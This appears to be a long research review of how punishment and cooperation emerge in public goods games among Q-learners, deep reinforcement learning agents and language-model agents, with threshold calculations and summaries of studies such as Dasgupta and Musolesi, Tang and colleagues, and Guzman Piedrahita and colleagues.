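Cooperation recovered by spreading from small clusters. In the run where it recovered, learners came to prefer cooperating if at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood, themselves included, had just cooperated, and defecting otherwise. A compact cluster could therefore grow at its edges, while isolated cooperators switched to defecting.

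### Cooperating by mistake

Some Q-learners cooperate with no punishment and no neighbours to reciprocate with. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, studied a single group of five fixed players who all played together in each round. Such a group is very different from a large well-mixed population. In the experiment most relevant here, Mintz and Fu compared only two synergy factors, 4.5 and 5.5.

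The learners were stateless. Each kept one value estimate for contributing and one for defecting, with no record of what others had done. At r = 4.5, contributing always yields a payoff 0.1 lower than defecting. Yet the average contribution rate over 100 runs was about 85 percent after 500 rounds for learners with a high learning rate and a low discount factor.

These learners explored by a different rule from the one based on ε. They contributed with probability

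1 / [1 + e^(−(Q_C − Q_D)/T)]

where Q_C and Q_D are the estimates for contributing and defecting, and T is the temperature. At a low temperature, a small lead in the estimates decides the choice. At a very high one, the learner might as well toss a coin. Mintz and Fu used T = 0.5. With accurate estimates, Q_C would be 0.1 below Q_D, and the learners would contribute 45 percent of the time. To contribute 85 percent of the time, a learner has to rate contributing about 0.87 higher than defecting, so its estimates must be badly wrong.

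A high learning rate allows such errors. With a discount factor of 0, as the learning rate approaches 1, each estimate approaches the payoff from the last time the learner took that action. The other four players can add up to 3.6 to this payoff, while the learner's own choice changes it by only 0.1. Suppose a learner earned 0 when it last defected, because everyone else defected too, and 3.5 when it last contributed, because everyone else contributed too. It will now contribute more than 99.9 percent of the time, although defecting was the better choice both times.

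Errors of this kind could favour either action, but *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains why they tend to favour cooperation. It analyses pairs of Q-learners that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and explore with a fixed probability ε. When one learner finds that defecting against a cooperator earns more, it starts to defect, and its opponent soon follows. Both then learn that defecting earns little. Because they have hardly tried cooperating since, their estimates for it still date from the time when both cooperated, so they return to cooperation at about the same time.

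Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It depends on rare exploration, which leaves old estimates in place for a long time, and it disappears if the learner updates the estimates for all its actions at the same rate. Something similar probably happened among Mintz and Fu's learners, although their exploration rule was different.

In a further set of runs, raising the temperature from a low level increased contributions at first, but beyond some point they fell towards 50 percent. At low temperatures, learners could settle too early on whichever action had happened to give high rewards.

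Mintz and Fu measured the 85 percent after 500 rounds, so it is unclear how long it would last. In some of Li and colleagues' runs, cooperation dropped sharply only after about 10,000 steps and then recovered. The two models differ in many ways, but 500 rounds may be too few to show how learners behave in the long run.

### Exploration compared with mutation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, treat each agent as a population of possible actions. The probability of an action changes through selection and exploration. Selection makes actions with above-average value more likely, while exploration keeps the others from disappearing and in this respect is mathematically like mutation.

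Mintz and Fu's equation for average behaviour has the same form. If x is the probability of contributing, then in the linear game, with time suitably scaled,

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)[r/(k + 1) − 1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

At x = 1/2 the logarithm is zero, so the balance falls at one half when r = k + 1, whatever the temperature. A higher temperature flattens the curve without moving its midpoint. Foster and colleagues proved the same for mutation in a game without punishment. At r = 4.5, however, the equation gives 45 percent, and the simulated learners reached 85 percent. The equation averages out the estimation errors, which seem to have caused most of the cooperation.

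Exploration can also change which outcome is stable. Geng and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting damages a shared environment. An intermediate amount of exploration weakened the learners' preference for defecting, which preserved the environment. If the learners also valued the future enough, they could reach cooperation from any starting point.

Too much exploration prevents learners from reciprocating. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2023 study of a learner playing against itself, no run reached cooperation when the exploration rate was 0.2. At that rate, the learner could no longer sustain a strategy of repeating actions that had worked and changing those that had not. Li and colleagues' formula gives a smaller effect, with the threshold rising from 2.66 to 2.89 when the exploration rate ε rises from 0.01 to 0.1.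 Mutation also raised the threshold in Hintze and Adami's simulations, but their players had no memory, so it could not have done so by disrupting reciprocity.

### Why a Q-learner would stop punishing

None of these learners could choose to punish. Suppose a stateless learner in the five-player game could decide whether to punish defectors, separately from whether to contribute. With γ = 0.2, each act of punishment lowers its payoff by 0.05. If half of its four co-players defect, punishing lowers its payoff by 0.1 a round on average, with no return. Its estimate for punishing therefore settles 0.1 below that for not punishing, and it stops punishing.

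Giving more weight to future rewards does not help a stateless learner. The update adds the same future value to its estimate whichever action it takes, so the gap of 0.1 does not change.

How often it still punishes depends on the exploration rule. A learner that chooses at random with probability ε = 0.01 punishes in only 0.5 percent of rounds. Under the temperature rule, it punishes with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1/T)). At the synergy threshold exactly half the players contribute, so half defect, and the loss of 0.1 applies. Putting the resulting share of punishers into r_c = 5 − 4ρ_P gives:

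| Temperature | Share who punish | Synergy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 5.0 |

A temperature of about 0.08 would reproduce the evolutionary threshold near 4.15, though the learners in this table would punish only because exploration keeps them trying an action they rate as worse. Exploration would thus supply punishers much as mutation did in the evolutionary simulations. But mutation keeps introducing punishers at the same rate however much they lose, while a learner using temperature tries punishing less often as punishing reduces its payoff more.

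The table applies to learners with accurate estimates. At r = 4, if each co-player contributes half the time, their choices alone give a learner's payoff a standard deviation of 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and frequent trials of both actions, the typical error in each estimate is then about 0.18, larger than the 0.1 loss the learner has to detect. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error falls to about 0.06. A fast learner could therefore go on punishing by mistake for some time, just as Mintz and Fu's learners went on contributing.

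Learners also have less reason to stop punishing once cooperation spreads. If only 5 percent of the others defect, punishing lowers a learner's payoff by 0.01 a round, and a learner with a temperature of 0.1 would punish about 48 percent of the time. An inherited tendency to punish drifted in much the same way when defectors were rare.

A learner whose table records its neighbours' actions could, in principle, learn that fining them makes them contribute later. But a Q-learning defector responds slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, one fine of 0.2 lowers its estimate for defecting by only 0.02, which will rarely change its next action. The punisher pays immediately, while any benefit comes many rounds later and may depend on fines from several players. Roberts's simulations avoided this problem by having defectors start contributing once their fines exceeded the cost.

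### Other work on table-based learners

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes other public goods studies, some of which predate the experiments above, that added rewards, reputation, conformity or more complex networks. Others mix Q-learning with imitation and often find more cooperation at some intermediate mixture than under either rule alone. The review's discussion of public goods games does not cover learners that decide whether to punish.

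It also names two weaknesses of the field: researchers have rarely tested the basic principles of these models in experiments with people, and other learning rules might reproduce the same behaviour. The information a learner can observe also matters, which fits the gap between the thresholds of 3.29 and 2.67.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, let table-based learners choose where to go instead of whether to contribute. They placed 448 permanent cooperators and 192 permanent defectors on a ring of 64 patches. The model had no synergy factor to vary and no punishment. Cooperators produced a resource that everyone used, and learned to move towards patches where it was plentiful, which caused crowding. Total welfare was about 2,199 when agents moved at random, 1,977 when both types learned at the same rate, and 1,599 for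 one pair of learning rates in which cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors.

Penalizing agents during training for the crowding they caused others raised those last two figures to 2,203 and 2,193. This penalty resembles a fine, but Zhang and Zhao built it into the rewards, so no agent had to give up any of its own reward to impose it. Some patterns of movement appeared and then vanished as training went on. If contributions do the same, a measured synergy threshold could depend on when researchers stop training.

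*LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) applies neural-network rather than table-based learners to spatial public goods games. According to the paper, most learning frameworks still impose punishment rules on agents, which limits what the agents can learn about punishment on their own.

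## Deep reinforcement learning when punishing is a choice

*Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) studies agents with neural networks that decide whether to punish. When punishers lost a net 3 points for punishing a defector, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended up defecting. When punishers gained a net 2 points instead, every population learned to cooperate.

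In most other experiments where trained agents punish, the motive also comes from an external bonus or fixed rule. One algorithm sustained punishment without either, by having agents forecast how others would react to a fine.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the Q-learner's table with a neural network, so agents can learn in settings with too many situations to list. Like a simple Q-learner, such an agent should stop punishing unless it learns to connect punishing now with better behaviour later.

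### Punishing at a loss and at a profit

Dasgupta and Musolesi trained populations of five agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent had one network for playing and another for punishing, and in some runs a third for choosing partners. Agents got a partner at the start of each episode, played ten rounds together, and could punish after every round. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, for 2,000 episodes each time.

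Depending on the run, agents could be punished by their partners, by uninvolved third parties, or by both. Each agent had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Where agents could choose partners, they saw everyone's score, and the chosen agent could not refuse.

Punishing always took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. An agent that punished a defector then received a bonus of 7 points in one scheme and 12 in the other.

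| Action | Punisher | Target | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

With the smaller bonus, punishment died out in every arrangement, even where punishers could build a reputation that might attract good partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute this to second-order free riding. That explanation fits the set-up, because agents change partners after ten rounds. With five agents paired at random, a defector that reforms will play three quarters of its later games with agents other than the one that punished it.

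But punishing was also inefficient. A punisher lost 3 points to take 3 from the defector, whereas in Hintze and Adami's simulations it lost 0.05 to take 0.2. The 3-point fine was large enough, since it led to cooperation under the larger bonus. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested no values between a loss of 3 and a gain of 2 for the punisher, so agents might still learn to punish at a loss of 0.75, which would match Hintze and Adami's ratio.

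The larger bonus removes the incentive for second-order free riding, so the agents no longer have to overcome it. In the evolutionary equations, a moralist earns γρ_D less than a plain cooperator. A bonus that exceeds the cost of punishing makes γ negative, so moralists earn more than plain cooperators whenever there are defectors to punish, whether or not the defectors change their behaviour. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the bonus to letting punishers take an offender's property, but the offender loses only 3 points while the punisher receives 12, so the other 9 must come from outside the population.

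Under this scheme, about 10 percent of agents still defected when only partners punished each other. Third-party punishment alone produced more cooperation, and both kinds together produced the most. But populations with only partner punishment earned the most total reward, because they punished the least. Those with only third-party punishment came second, and those with both kinds earned the least.

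### Learning whom to punish

Part of the difference came from agents punishing cooperators. When only partners could punish each other, agents punished a lot early in training, much of that punishment fell on cooperators, and defection stayed high. From about episode 140, agents began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and by about episode 265 they punished only defectors. Cooperation didn't start rising quickly until around episode 350. The delay fits the threshold formula, in which fines on cooperators cancel fines on defectors.

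Third parties targeted defectors more accurately from the start, and cooperation rose sooner. But they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly that agents saw too few defectors to learn to tell them from cooperators. Each punishment of a cooperator destroyed 13 points, and populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many chances to make this mistake.

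When partners punished each other and could not choose whom to play with, small cycles continued after episode 750. Defection increased, punishment increased in response, and defection fell again. Hintze and Adami expected similar cycles near their threshold, but here the bonus gave agents an incentive to punish again.

Partner choice smoothed out these cycles. Agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time, and where partners did the punishing, agents also learned to favour those who punished defectors. Punishment still wasn't worthwhile under the smaller bonus.

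More information did not always help, as populations ended up defecting when the network that decided on punishment received reputations as input. Leaving reputations out probably helped by making agents respond to what a player had just done rather than to its record.

When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed punishment and partner choice but let agents see reputations and past moves, every agent defected. The Q-learners of Li and colleagues returned favours without punishment, but they met the same neighbours every round. Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like those of five, so the small population does not seem to explain their main results.

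### A fixed rule for punishing

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, take the decision to punish away from the learning agent. Their method from May 2026, called APC, works as follows:

1. Each agent trains a network to identify which actions by another agent would hurt it most. The network gives each possible action a probability, with higher values for more harmful actions. The agent then stops training this network.
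2. The agent treats an action as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. With two possible actions, that means above one half.
3. The agent punishes every defection at first. It then checks at regular intervals whether the other agent is defecting less. Its probability of punishing is the share of past intervals in which punishment seemed to work, so if punishment failed in three out of ten, the probability is 0.7. Intervals with almost no defection count as successes.
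4. The most harmful action brings the full fine, δ, and costs the punisher the full amount, c. Milder defections reduce both. When Tang and colleagues added partial contributions to a public goods game, players who contributed a little received 70 to 79 percent of the full fine.
5. A separate network learns how to play, using rewards that include the fines received and the costs of punishing.

Agents therefore learn whom to punish and how to avoid fines, but they do not learn whether punishing is worth its cost. They punish less only when the target does not respond.

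Tang and colleagues analyse a repeated public goods game with n players, who each decide whether to contribute an endowment e. If everyone punishes every defector, contributing earns more than defecting when

er/n − e + (n − 1)δ > 0

Here (n − 1)δ is the total fine on a defector. The cost c does not appear because an agent has to punish other defectors whether or not it contributes.

This is the same as the mean-field threshold when every player punishes. In the earlier notation, e is 1, n is k + 1 and (n − 1)δ is β, so the condition becomes r > (k + 1)(1 − β). The agents learn by policy gradient, adjusting the probability of each action in the direction that raises expected reward. They therefore become more likely to contribute under the same condition that makes cooperators increase in an evolving population.

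With n = 5, e = 1 and r = 3, the condition is 0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0, or δ > 0.1. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying both δ and c from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1.

| Fine per punisher (δ) | Predicted gain from contributing | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Only if c was 0.4 or less |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | At every cost tested |

At low costs, the change occurs where the formula predicts. Tang and colleagues varied only the fine and the cost, but lowering the fine at a fixed r crosses the same boundary as lowering r at a fixed fine. Their grid is therefore a fair test of when an agent does better by contributing, as long as everyone punishes.

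They describe the results as highly consistent with their theory, although c should make no difference under the theory. They explain the effect of c by arguing that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the fine is small. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the other four players each contribute half the time. Each additional contributor gives the agent 0.6 from the pot and saves it c in punishing costs, so the standard deviation of its reward is 0.6 + c. When c = 1.4, this is 2, five times the 0.4 that the agent gains by contributing when δ = 0.2.

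The rule for reducing punishment could make this worse. At δ = 0.2, contributing gives a higher payoff than defecting only if the others punish more than half of all defections. If agents learn slowly, punishment may look ineffective, and the probability of punishing could fall below one half before they have learned to contribute.

For their main public goods runs, Tang and colleagues set both δ and c to 0.7, so four punishers together took 2.8 from a defector who saved only 0.4 by not contributing. With fines that large, agents would do better to contribute even if everything they put into the pot were lost. Cooperation in these runs therefore provides little evidence about the synergy factor, and no evidence about whether agents would choose to punish.

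### What happened with a plain punish action

Tang and colleagues also tested methods that let agents choose to punish, using four games played on a map:

- **Coin Game:** two agents earn points for collecting coins, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2 points.
- **Snowdrift:** four agents can clear piles of snow. Clearing a pile gives everyone 6 points and costs the agent that clears it 4.
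- **Stag hunt:** four agents can hunt hares alone for 1 point or cooperate to catch a stag for 10 shared points.
- **Foraging:** some of the 12 agents can pick forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of the berries that the others pick.

Independent learners given a punish action did not learn to use it effectively. They kept taking each other's coins in the Coin Game, waited for others to clear the snow in the snowdrift game, and hunted hares instead of stags in the stag hunt. None learned to deter others from picking forbidden berries.

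Some methods that change how agents learn from one another did better. One that mixes agents' rewards solved the Coin Game, though more slowly than APC, and also did well in the public goods game. Since this method rewards each agent partly for the others' gains, its success doesn't show that selfish agents learned to punish. Another method trained a separate punishing network to maximise everyone's combined reward, but failed to stop coin-taking.

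APC did best in all four games. Tang and colleagues then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered.

| Total reward | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained network for identifying defection | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| Punishment probability fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the effect came from punishing the right actions. Adjusting the probability of punishing hardly mattered when all the agents used APC, because they soon stopped defecting. But it did keep an agent from repeatedly losing payoff by punishing an opponent that followed a fixed rule of always defecting.

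### Punishment in resource games

In games where agents gather food on a map, punishment is often a beam that one agent fires at another. Agents can have reasons to fire it other than enforcing cooperation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) gave apple harvesters a beam that temporarily removed the agent it hit, leaving more apples for the others. Because the benefit came from removing a competitor, an agent could gain from hitting a careful harvester as well as a greedy one.

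Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents an added reason to punish the same behaviour as everyone else. All agents could see a record of who had fired at whom, and each used it to train a network to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent received a bonus for punishing when its network predicted disapproval, and a penalty for punishing when it did not.

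The agents played two games. In one, they had to agree on a colour of berry to plant, and berries grew faster when one colour dominated. In the other, they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. In both, an agent could earn more by eating while others did the work. A first hit from the beam froze an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removed it for another 25 steps and took 10 points from it.

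Agents with the bonus agreed on a colour or a kind of pollution more often and earned more in total, even without counting the bonus. They hit each other about as often as agents without the bonus in the berry game, and more often in the cleaning game. Agents without the bonus also fired often, partly to compete for food, but their fire did less to discourage free riding. So cooperation can fail even when agents punish each other.

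The bonus rewards agreement with the group, whatever the group punishes. Half of the agents in the berry game preferred red berries and half preferred green, yet some populations settled on blue, which nobody preferred. Early accidents could decide the outcome, because agents copied and reinforced whatever pattern of punishment appeared first.

The method also worked only if Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the prediction network partway through. If training continued, total reward rose quickly and then fell, possibly because free riding had become so rare that the network had too few examples to keep predicting disapproval of it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's third parties may have had a similar problem, since cooperation left them with few defectors to learn from.

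A bonus for punishing can also distract agents from the game. When Tang and colleagues tried a norm-based method of this kind in the Coin Game, both agents learned to collect the bonus by punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for punishing those who broke a rule about berries. Adding "silly rules", which banned harmless behaviour, made it easier for agents to learn what deserved punishment, so they punished fewer innocent players. Dasgupta and Musolesi based their profitable scheme on this work, but they object that berries were plentiful in the environment, so an agent's interest did not conflict with the group's.

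In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), individual agents cannot choose whether to punish. Each agent learns from its rewards which role to take, such as hunting or cleaning a settlement. A table shared by the whole group sets how much an agent in one role must give to, or take from, an agent in another. The program makes random changes to this table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff.

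The resulting tables often rewarded agents for taking on useful roles that were otherwise unrewarding. But selection acted on the rules of a whole group, and no agent could save resources by refusing to enforce them. Yaman and colleagues assume that a further norm makes everyone take part, which excludes second-order free riding. Their sanctions also transfer resources between agents instead of destroying them.

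### Agents that forecast the effect of a fine

The best evidence that self-interested learners can sustain punishment comes from *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2008). Its agents punished because they predicted it would make others cooperate more, which would raise their own future rewards. They received no bonus for punishing, and no rule forced them to do it.

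The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In the simplest version, they form a ring, and each can punish only the next one along. Every agent has a probability of cooperating and a probability of punishing. It learns when to cooperate from its own rewards, including the fines it receives. To decide how often to punish, it compares punishing more often, less often, and equally often.

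To compare them, the agent looks at how its target's behaviour has changed over the last ten rounds. Suppose its estimate of the target's chance of cooperating rose from 50 to 60 percent, an average of 1 percentage point a round, and the agent punished in eight of the ten rounds. The algorithm credits 0.8 of that point to punishing and 0.2 to not punishing. It therefore predicts a 60.8 percent chance of cooperation after punishing and 60.2 percent otherwise. If the extra cooperation is worth more than the cost of punishing, the agent punishes more often.

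Groups of up to 20 agents reached almost full cooperation, and groups of up to 256 cooperated at a high level. When each of the 256 agents could punish ten others, they also approached full cooperation, but took longer to learn. According to 't Hoen and colleagues, each agent then punished less because others shared the punishing, but they give no figures for this.

In the most informative part of the study, a control experiment, 't Hoen and colleagues changed the algorithm so that agents assumed nobody would react to their behaviour. These agents learned to stop punishing, and then everyone defected. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents' ability to forecast reactions. This result, like Dasgupta and Musolesi's, supports the prediction that learners will abandon punishment if they consider only its immediate cost.

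However, several features of the experiment made punishing easier to learn. Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by only 0.1, and the fine was large enough that a 20 percent chance of receiving it made cooperation the better choice. In the ring, each defector also had only one possible punisher, so an agent could not rely on another agent to punish.

Rewards also grew with group size, from 1 point per agent in a fully cooperative group of four to 30 per agent in a fully cooperative group of 256. If rewards rose evenly from zero as more agents cooperated, an extra cooperator was worth about 0.12 a round to every agent even in the largest group, which is more than the cost of punishing. At a fixed synergy factor r, each extra contribution would be worth 1/64 as much to a player in a group of 256 as in a group of four. The results for large groups therefore don't show that punishment would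 survive at a fixed r as groups grow.

The method of assigning credit is also crude, because it attributes the whole change in a target's behaviour to the agent's own choices, mostly to whichever choice it made more often. If several agents can punish the same target, one that rarely punishes may wrongly credit the target's improvement to not punishing. The error can correct itself if cooperation later falls, because the agent will then attribute the fall to not punishing.

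In groups of four, agents ended up almost always cooperating and punishing about half the time, whatever probabilities they started with. 't Hoen and colleagues explain that agents first punished more than necessary, then cut back until the loss of cooperation outweighed what they saved by punishing less. But with almost no defectors left, the probability of punishing could drift, as it did in the evolutionary simulations. Random increases and decreases of the size this algorithm uses would also keep that probability near one half. The final level of punishment is therefore weaker evidence of a motive to punish than the comparison with agents that could not forecast reactions.

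Punishing benefited the punisher for much the same reasons as in Roberts's evolutionary model, but these defectors learned from their own rewards how to respond to fines, which makes the result more convincing. However, all the agents used the same algorithm, and none could retaliate against its punisher. In a large well-mixed population, an agent could not measure the effect of a fine, because it would rarely meet its target again.

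### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study in which learning agents meet in random groups, choose whether to pay for punishment, and play at a range of synergy factors.

| Study | Synergy factor | Who plays together | Who decides on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, public goods game | Varied | Neighbours on a lattice | No punishment |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Neighbours on a lattice | Chance, which makes some cooperators punish |
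| Dasgupta and Musolesi | None | Pairs, random or chosen | The agents |
| Tang and colleagues, public goods game | Fixed at 3 | The same five agents | A built-in rule |
| 't Hoen and colleagues | Not varied | The same group throughout | The agents |

The results can't simply be combined to predict a threshold, because the formula requires the share of agents who punish, and in these experiments that share depended on features that a well-mixed game with costly punishment would lack. Tang and colleagues obtained punishers by writing a rule, Dasgupta and Musolesi by rewarding them, and 't Hoen and colleagues by keeping agents together long enough for fines to be worthwhile.

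## Language-model agents that can pay to punish

Some language models contribute most of their tokens to a shared pot at synergy factors where contributing would die out in an evolving population. In one game with a synergy factor of 1.6, agents running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in groups of seven contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens. Without punishment, an evolving population would need a synergy factor of 7 to favour contributing in groups of that size. Agents running OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of only 5.4 tokens in the same game.

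In these experiments, researchers describe the game in a written prompt, and the model replies with a decision. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during play. An agent can still adapt, because its prompt usually includes the results of earlier rounds and sometimes those of successful peers. Researchers can also run a kind of evolution by keeping only the prompts of the agents that earn the most.

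A language model, unlike a Q-learner, starts with tendencies learned from its training text, which includes many accounts of how people cooperate and probably of the public goods game itself.

### Contributing where it seems not to pay

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. It tested nine models or model settings between January and March 2025, including some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

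In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. They then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute, and each group's pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 further tokens on one another, and each token spent either gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. Agents saw data from the last five rounds, but the program reshuffled identities every round, so no agent could single out another to reward or punish for its behavior in earlier rounds.

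| Players | Contribution (out of 20) | Free riders | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per agent per round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
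| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each, and the others come from five runs each.

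The last column is a calculation from the published payoffs. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so without punishment the average agent would earn 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token it contributed. Each token spent on punishment also takes 3 from the punished agent, so the group loses 4. The Llama agents would have earned an average of 51.2 tokens a round without punishment but earned 46.8, which implies that each spent about 1.1 tokens a round on punishment.

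A low ratio of punishments to rewards can reflect either little punishment or many rewards. GPT-4o agents almost never punished, each spending about one token on punishment over 25 rounds. Llama agents punished regularly, but their ratio was low because they also gave away about 18 tokens a round in rewards.

In a group of seven, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. Six punishment tokens would cancel that gain. At the estimated rate of punishment, six Llama agents could have taken about 20 tokens from a lone free rider if all six had aimed their punishment at it. A Llama agent usually received 18 tokens in rewards, and losing them would also have made free riding unprofitable. The threshold formula omits rewards, so high contributions at r = 1.6 do not contradict it if the agents rewarded only contributors. Fines cannot explain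 GPT-4o's contributions, because at its rate of punishment they would have taken less than 1 token from a free rider.

Payoffs also cannot explain why the Llama agents paid for sanctions. An agent that stopped giving rewards would have kept about 18 more tokens a round, and others could not have held it responsible later because identities were reshuffled. Selection or reward-based learning would tend to remove such generosity, but a model with fixed weights can continue it indefinitely.

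The Llama agents contributed about 94 percent of their tokens at synergy factors of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5. The o1-mini agents contributed 20, 27 and 7 percent, so they gave least at 2.5, where they lost the least on each token contributed. Llama's contributions also stayed at 94 percent when fines were reduced to 1 token. Each changed setting had only one run, and all three synergy factors are far below 7, so a threshold would have appeared only if sanctions had lowered it into that range. Still, the formula gives the conditions under which contributing raises an agent's own payoff, so it can predict behaviour only for agents that respond to payoffs.

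Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' written explanations, which also differed between models. Models that became more cooperative over time gave cooperation as a reason in 91.5 percent of their contribution decisions, compared with 28.1 percent for o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision, though. The researchers conclude that reasoning models tend to free-ride, which fits o1-mini and about half of o1-preview's decisions. It fits o3-mini less well, because at its low and medium settings o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount of around 10 tokens.

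### Fines that lower contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) tested peer punishment closer to that in the evolutionary models, because its agents could not choose their group or give rewards. Four copies of the same model played together for ten rounds. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every player, which corresponds to r = 1.6, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which dates from 2024.

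| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered every model's. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones. This is antisocial punishment, which raises the synergy threshold instead of lowering it.

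The largest model mostly punished low contributors. If the last column counts punishment tokens, an agent running this model saved 0.6 by withholding a token but lost 0.75 in fines, so contributing earned more than free riding. Contributions still did not rise. Teo argues that these models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the general type of game and stick to it. Without punishment, their contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, whereas people's usually decline.

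The antisocial punishment seems more likely to come from a gap in the prompt than from revenge. The published punishment prompt lists what everyone put in the pot but does not explain what the pot is for, so a model had little reason to single out those who contributed less. Agents that had received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next, and calling the punishments "fees", "deductions" or "points" made no consistent difference. The program also counted unreadable replies as decisions not to punish, so agents may have tried to punish more often than the results show.

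Other 2026 experiments assign punishment to particular agents. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a single leader can fine the other members, and nobody can fine the leader. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds elected managers and varies how visible punishments are. If only a leader can punish, there is no second-order free riding among ordinary members, because they cannot leave punishment to one another. But this arrangement cannot show whether many agents would each pay a share of the cost of punishing.

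### Strategies that pass between generations

Selection can act on language-model agents if successful strategies spread through their prompts. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) applied this kind of selection to agents playing a donor game. Twelve agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. No two agents met again, but the donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round and how the recipient's own partner had behaved before that.

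After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Without punishment, resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. In a second version, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

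| Model | Encounters with punishment | Final resources compared with no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |

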